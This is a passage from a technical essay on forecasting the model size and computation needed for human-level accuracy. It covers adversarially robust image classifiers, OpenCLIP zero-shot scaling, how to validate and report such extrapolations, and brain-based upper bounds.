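| 23 million | 31 million | 64.4% | 7.4 points |
| 92 million | 125 million | 69.8% | 5.3 points |
| 366 million | 500 million | 73.6% | 3.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | 2 billion | 76.4% | 2.8 points |
| 5.9 billion | 8 billion | 78.5% | 2.0 points |
| 23 billion | 32 billion | 79.9% | 1.5 points |
| No limit | No limit | 83.7% | |

Each gain is about 72% of the one before, because 4^(−0.24) is 0.72. Enlarging only the model adds much less. From the record network's size, quadrupling the parameters alone would add 1.25 points, and quadrupling them again would add 0.9. Unlimited growth in size from that point, without more data, would add 4.4 points in total.

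Assuming that each quadrupling adds 3.9 points, as the last measured step in the table did, gives a very different answer. The estimated human score on this test is 90.46%, which is 16.75 points above the record, so reaching it would take 4.3 quadruplings, to about 150 billion parameters and 200 billion pictures. The fitted curve predicts 81% at that scale and never reaches the human score.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10^30 operations given an unlimited supply of perfect training images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This is about 700 million times the computation used for their record result. The total is so high partly because each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

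By their formula, 10^30 operations would be best used to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion pictures. Its predicted accuracy is 88.7%, slightly below the human score, so 10^30 operations is better read as the computation needed to get close to the plateau. The fit covered about five quadruplings of computation, and the projection extends another 16, or 3.2 times the fitted range. None of the accurate forecasts in the earlier comparison had a ratio that high.

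### How people do on the altered pictures

The human score comes from a small test of three members of the research team. AutoAttack had made the record network mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. The three labelled the altered versions of these pictures, then the originals, and rated their confidence in each label as high or low. On average, they labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated an overall human accuracy of 90.46% by assuming that the three would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures the network got right.

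That assumption probably makes the score too high, since people make some mistakes even on easy pictures. The alterations were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse on alterations designed to fool them. On the other hand, the participants had no special training. They also mislabelled at least a tenth of the originals, so some of their mistakes came from the tiny pictures themselves.

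Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. In one, a horse looked like a different animal. The researchers also gave the pictures to GPT-4, and counted a picture as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports that a lecture audience misread two altered pictures in the same way as a model.

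Like wrong labels on ImageNet, invalid pictures limit measured accuracy. Removing them raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The gap hardly changes, from 16.75 to 17 points, so invalid pictures explain why people don't reach 100% but not why the network is so far behind them.

Bartoldson and colleagues saw the agreement between the human score and their predicted plateau as support for both. The agreement is suggestive, but the plateau could easily have come out a few points lower, since it falls to 87% with their other formula and to 84% with the images they actually had.

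A network that matched people's robust accuracy might still classify pictures differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four robust ImageNet networks on 1,008 pictures generated to make pairs of the networks disagree. The networks predicted individual people's choices about half the time, roughly chance level. The majority choice of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time.

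### Where the two studies differ

Both studies concluded that more computation would not be enough and that the field needed more efficient methods. However, their estimates of how much computation improves accuracy differ greatly. At around 60% accuracy, quadrupling the computation adds 0.8 points under the 2023 law and about 3.5 points under the 2024 formula, assuming the latter uses the best generator's pictures and splits the increase evenly between model and data.

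The earlier law was far too pessimistic for networks trained on more data. It predicts that raising accuracy from 60.14% to 73.71% would take about 700 million times as much computation, or about 800,000 times with the most favourable rounding of the exponent. The network that set the 73.71% record used about 34 times as much computation as the largest network in the 2023 experiments would need for its longest training schedule. Most of the difference came from using better synthetic pictures and far more of them.

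The 2023 law implies that accuracy keeps rising indefinitely, though extremely slowly, while the 2024 formula implies that it eventually plateaus. Neither experiment included networks with accuracy anywhere near 90%, so we can't tell from the measurements whether accuracy plateaus.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The highest published score from these two years under the standard test appears to be 74.97%, which is 1.3 points above the 2024 record. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached it in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* with a transformer similar in size to the earlier record networks. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points because the test has only 10,000 pictures, so even this improvement is not measured very precisely.

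Their experiments also separate size from length of training. All the networks learned from the same collection of 50 million synthetic pictures.

| Network | Passes through the training data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base transformer | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Large transformer | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Base transformer | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Large transformer | 10,000 | 74.97% |

The large design has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the base one, so size alone added 0.9 points per quadrupling. Training the base network three times as long added 1.2 points. If each pass covers 50,000 images, as is usual on this benchmark, the best network processed about 500 million training examples. The 2024 formula predicts that a WideResNet of that size, trained on that many examples, would score about 73.4% on the easier test, or 72.5% on AutoAttack. The transformer therefore scored 2 to 3 points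 higher than the formula predicts, a modest gain from a change of design.

Gains in 2026 have been similarly small. Huang and colleagues raised the base transformer's score from 71.31% to 72.03% by training it to imitate some of an image generator's internal features. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still uses the 2024 record network as a baseline. That network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, but RobustBench had not added the transformer's result.

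*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, on a different test, for a network that uses randomness when it classifies a picture. RobustBench excludes such methods because, as Huang and colleagues explain, they often fail against attacks designed for them and take more care and computation to test properly.

These results so far fit the 2024 projection of slow gains, but they are a weak test of it. The formula predicts 76% to 78% for a run with several times the record network's parameters and a matching amount of data, but nobody has published one. The best standard score is still 15 points below the proposed plateau, too far to show whether the plateau exists.

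## Checking and reporting an estimate

A forecaster can test an extrapolation method before a model of the projected size exists by setting aside the largest model already trained, predicting its score from the smaller ones, and comparing the prediction with the actual score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a scaling law this way, by how well it predicts held-out runs at the scale where decisions will be made.

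In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most reported no meaningful validation. Only 17 provided the scores or trained models that an outsider would need to validate the results. The survey also found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be projected and stay accurate.

### Predicting the largest OpenCLIP model

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) published enough scores in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* to try such an estimate. They trained OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on public collections of captioned pictures from the research organisation LAION. All the models in the table learned from the same 2.3 billion picture-caption pairs, and the accuracies are zero-shot top-1 scores on ImageNet. In each model's name, the letter stands for its size and the number is the width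 in pixels of the patches it cuts a picture into. The parameter counts include the network that reads the captions.

| Model | Parameters | Pairs processed, with repeats | Accuracy | Gain per quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 151 million | 34 billion | 66.5% | |
| B/16 | 150 million | 34 billion | 70.2% | |
| L/14 | 428 million | 34 billion | 75.2% | 6.6 points (from B/16) |
| H/14 | 986 million | 34 billion | 78.0% | 4.6 points (from L/14) |
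| g/14, first version | 1.37 billion | 13 billion | 76.7% | −5.5 points (from H/14) |
| g/14, retrained | 1.37 billion | 34.5 billion | 78.4% | 1.8 points (from H/14) |
| G/14 | 2.54 billion | 32 billion, plus final tuning | 80.1% | 3.1 points (from H/14) |

The last two models came later. The score of the retrained g/14 is from the *Model card for CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K*, and Wortsman (2023) described G/14 in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*.

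The gain shrinks from B/16 to L/14 to H/14 to G/14, but patch width changes along the way as well as model size. B/16 scores 3.75 points higher than B/32 with almost the same number of parameters. Its patches are half as wide, so it cuts each picture into four times as many pieces and does 2.8 times as much computation per pair. A forecaster who started from B/32 would measure a gain of 11.6 points per quadrupling of parameters up to L/14, instead of the 6.6 measured from B/16.

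The amount of training also matters. The first g/14 scored below the smaller H/14 because it had processed far fewer pairs. Among models that processed 13 billion pairs, B/16, L/14 and g/14 score 68.1%, 73.1% and 76.7%, so the gain per quadrupling of model size falls from 6.6 points in the first step to 4.2 in the second. The number of distinct pictures affects the gain too. On a subset of 80 million pairs, going from B/16 to L/14 added only 4.7 points per quadrupling, even with 34 billion pairs processed.

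L/14 and H/14 make the cleanest comparison, since they share a patch width, a dataset and a length of training. H/14 is 2.30 times the size of L/14, or 0.60 of a quadrupling, and G/14 is another 0.68 of a quadrupling larger. With a constant gain, the predicted accuracy of G/14 is

77.97 + 4.60 × 0.68 = 81.1%

The error falls from 24.80% to 22.03% between L/14 and H/14, so a power law through these two models has an exponent of −0.142. It predicts an error of 22.03 × 2.58^(−0.142) = 19.3% for G/14, which is an accuracy of 80.7%. A power law with a floor has three constants, so it needs a third model. Fitted through B/16, L/14 and H/14, it has an error floor of 14.6% and predicts an accuracy of 80.2% for G/14.

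All three predictions are close to the measured 80.1%, and the curve with the floor is nearly exact. However, Wortsman reached 80.1% by averaging the parameters of three versions of the model, which was not done for H/14. The best single version scored 79.45%, and the three predictions exceed that by 1.7, 1.3 and 0.8 points.

Unlike the smaller models, G/14 also saw only half the patches of each picture during the main stage of training, to save computation. Cherti and colleagues had predicted 80.5% for this size from a power law in computation, with an exponent of −0.11. Hiding half the patches removes nearly half the computation, which lowers their prediction to about 79%. The model scored 79.07% at the end of the main stage.

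The retrained g/14 is a fairer test because its training was closer to that of H/14. The constant gain, the power law and the power law with a floor predict 79.1%, 79.0% and 78.8% for it, and Cherti and colleagues predicted 79.1%. It scored 78.4%. All four predictions were slightly too high, even though g/14 is only 1.4 times the size of H/14.

### A small miss in accuracy and a large one in size

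Predicting accuracy well is not enough to estimate the required model size. The target here is 88%, roughly the most that a viewer who recognised everything could score without learning the labellers' habits. The table gives the model size at which each curve reaches that target, before and after G/14 is added to the fit.

| Fitted to | Constant gain | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| L/14 and H/14 | 20 billion | 71 billion |
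| H/14 and G/14 (averaged version, 80.1%) | 85 billion | 280 billion |
| H/14 and G/14 (best single version, 79.45%) | 600 billion | 3.8 trillion |

The straight line missed G/14 by less than 2 points, but correcting that miss multiplies the required size by 4 to 30. The curve with an error floor made the best prediction, but it levels off at 85.4% and never reaches 88%. If H/14 had scored 0.2 points higher, the fitted error floor would drop to 11.6%, putting the target just within reach. That change is smaller than the 0.4-point difference between two B/32 models that Cherti and colleagues trained with identical settings.

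Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, tested their predictions more thoroughly. Many of the earlier OpenCLIP runs had repeated their data up to about 17 times, so Nezhurina and colleagues fitted only runs with little repetition. They used 15 model designs, each with up to 11 training lengths. To choose a formula, they fitted each candidate to the runs below a compute threshold and measured its error on the runs above it. A formula with an irreducible error term predicted the larger runs better than one without.

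They also gave each prediction a 95% interval. For an L/14 trained on 12.8 billion pairs from DataComp, another public collection, they predicted 79.6% (78.8% to 80.4%). Another group's model had scored 79.2%, which is within that interval. For MaMMUT, a similar model that also learns to write captions, they predicted 82.0% (81.5% to 82.6%), but it scored 80.3%, which is below the interval.

Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the second miss to repetition, because MaMMUT trained on its 1.4 billion pairs about nine times. That may be right, but the L/14 repeated the same collection just as often and fell short by only 0.4 points, so repetition would have to hurt MaMMUT much more. Whatever the reason, the interval covered only the uncertainty in the fitted constants, not the effect of training a model under different conditions from those in the fit.

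### What to report with an estimate

A useful report of an estimate gives the fitted range and the distance projected beyond it. Without these, a reader has little basis for judging a claim that OpenCLIP needs 20 billion parameters to reach 88%. H/14 and G/14 are 0.7 quadruplings apart, and the sizes in the last two rows of the table lie 2.5 to 5.3 quadruplings beyond G/14. The projection is therefore about 4 to 8 times as long as the fitted range, a higher ratio than for any of the accurate forecasts described earlier.

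The answer should be a range that covers several curves and several plausible gains. Here the range would be 85 billion to 3.8 trillion parameters, with a warning that a curve with a floor may never reach the target.

The report should also state what the forecast holds fixed. For OpenCLIP, this includes LAION's captions, about 34 billion pairs processed, 224×224-pixel images, 14-pixel patches and CLIP's matching task. Changing one of these can affect accuracy more than changing the model's size. The L/14 trained on DataComp scored 4 points higher than the one trained on LAION's pairs, with the same number of parameters and less than half as much training. BASIC has already passed 88% zero-shot accuracy with an image network of 2.4 billion parameters, though it was trained partly on Google's labelled images, whose categories cover 973 of ImageNet's 1,000.

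Last, the forecaster should name a model size, closer to that of existing models, at which the estimate could be tested. A 10-billion-parameter OpenCLIP model would be four times the size of G/14. The curves predict that its accuracy would be between 81.4% and 83.2%, so a score below 81% or above 84% would be evidence against all of them. Training such a model would be expensive, but far cheaper than training one with 3.8 trillion parameters.

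The running example would look much weaker if its author reported it this way. It projects 6.5 quadruplings of model size from a single measured one, and its estimates range from 3.3 trillion parameters to about 3 × 10^20, or no model is large enough. A useful test would be to train a model with 6.4 billion parameters, for which the straight line predicts 86.0% and the other curves predict between 85.2% and 85.5%. The gap between these predictions is larger than the noise, but small enough that the forecaster would have to keep the training procedure the same.

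The checklist in *(Mis)Fitting* adds details that let other people repeat the fit, such as the number of models, the fitting procedure and the way of counting parameters. The counting method matters because the gain from L/14 to H/14 rises from 4.6 to 5.2 points per quadrupling if we leave the network that reads captions out of the count.

### Comparing the estimate with the brain

Comparing the estimate with the human brain gives a check that doesn't depend on any accuracy curve. People recognise most objects in well under a second, so the computing a brain can do in that time should be enough for the task. Dewey (2021), in *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, used this idea to set an upper bound on model size.

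1. A 2020 review of the neuroscience by Joseph Carlsmith suggests that one second of brain activity is worth roughly 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations.
2. If a model performs about 10 operations per parameter each time it processes an input, matching one second of brain activity takes 10^12 to 10^16 parameters.
3. Dewey then assumes that the brain uses all this capacity as well as possible on the task in question, like a model trained until it stops improving.
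4. Developers with a fixed computing budget stop training earlier and use a larger model instead. From the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, Dewey calculates that this model must be 2 to 2.25 times larger to reach the same loss.

The result is 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters for anything a person can do in a second. The third step makes this a generous bound, since no brain is used entirely for one task. Dewey also notes that the human genome holds far too little information to set each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses (the connections between neurons) individually, so a much smaller model might perform as well.

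In mid-2022, Dewey added that the page already felt out of date because it did not account for Chinchilla and the advantage of training on more data. The broad conclusions still seemed reasonable to Dewey, but he had not checked how the new results would change the numbers. They probably change the bound only modestly. Under the two-variable formula for language models, a model that makes the best use of its compute budget has equal size and data terms, so its reducible loss is twice that of an equally large model with unlimited data. With the exponent of 0.353 given earlier, making up the difference takes a model 2^(1/0.353), or about 7, times larger. Replacing Dewey's factor of 2 with 7 matters little in a range that spans four orders of magnitude.

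This range is so wide that it includes three of the running example's four finite answers. Only 3 × 10^20 is above it.

Counting synapses gives a similar figure with similar problems. Orhan used an estimate of 100 trillion synapses for human vision, about 40,000 times the 2.5 billion parameters in the permissive projection. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) uses the same number as an extremely loose estimate for the entire brain. Some neuroscientific results suggest that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters. But people who lose half their brain early in childhood can still develop surprisingly well, so the brain may have much more capacity than it needs.

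Vision models that rival people on ImageNet are far smaller than any of these figures. Even if the visual cortex were equivalent to only 100 billion parameters, it would be about 40 times the size of BASIC's image network. Part of the gap arises because many image networks apply one small filter across the whole picture, while the brain needs separate connections for every part of the visual field. The brain also processes motion and depth and combines input from two eyes, none of which ImageNet tests.

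Better training may explain more of it. Language models once seemed to need hundreds of billions of parameters to do what much smaller ones do now, as the later results on MATH show. The size a model needs to match people depends heavily on how well its developers know how to train it, which a count of synapses doesn't measure.

Gwern reverses the usual argument by using extrapolations to draw a conclusion about brains. If artificial networks had a fundamentally worse design than brains, their scaling laws should break often or level off far below human performance. Instead, Gwern argues, projections to human level generally don't give absurd sizes such as quadrillions of parameters. Baidu's 732 million parameters and Orhan's 2.5 billion fit this claim, but the 10^35 parameters for competition mathematics don't, nor does the running example once its curve bends. Because the projected size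 depends so heavily on the curve, a modest one is weak evidence about the brain's design.

A comparison with the human brain can rule out the claim that a task people do at a glance inherently requires 10^20 parameters. If a forecast gives that answer, the problem more likely lies in the method, the training data or the curve. But this reasoning applies only to scores that people reach, and they probably don't reach 95% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's original labels.

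The comparison can't show that a smaller estimate is correct, or that a particular method will work for a model the size of the brain. Dewey's bound assumes efficient training with enough data, and by the same scaling laws, the amount needed could be anywhere from 10^12 to 10^26 examples.
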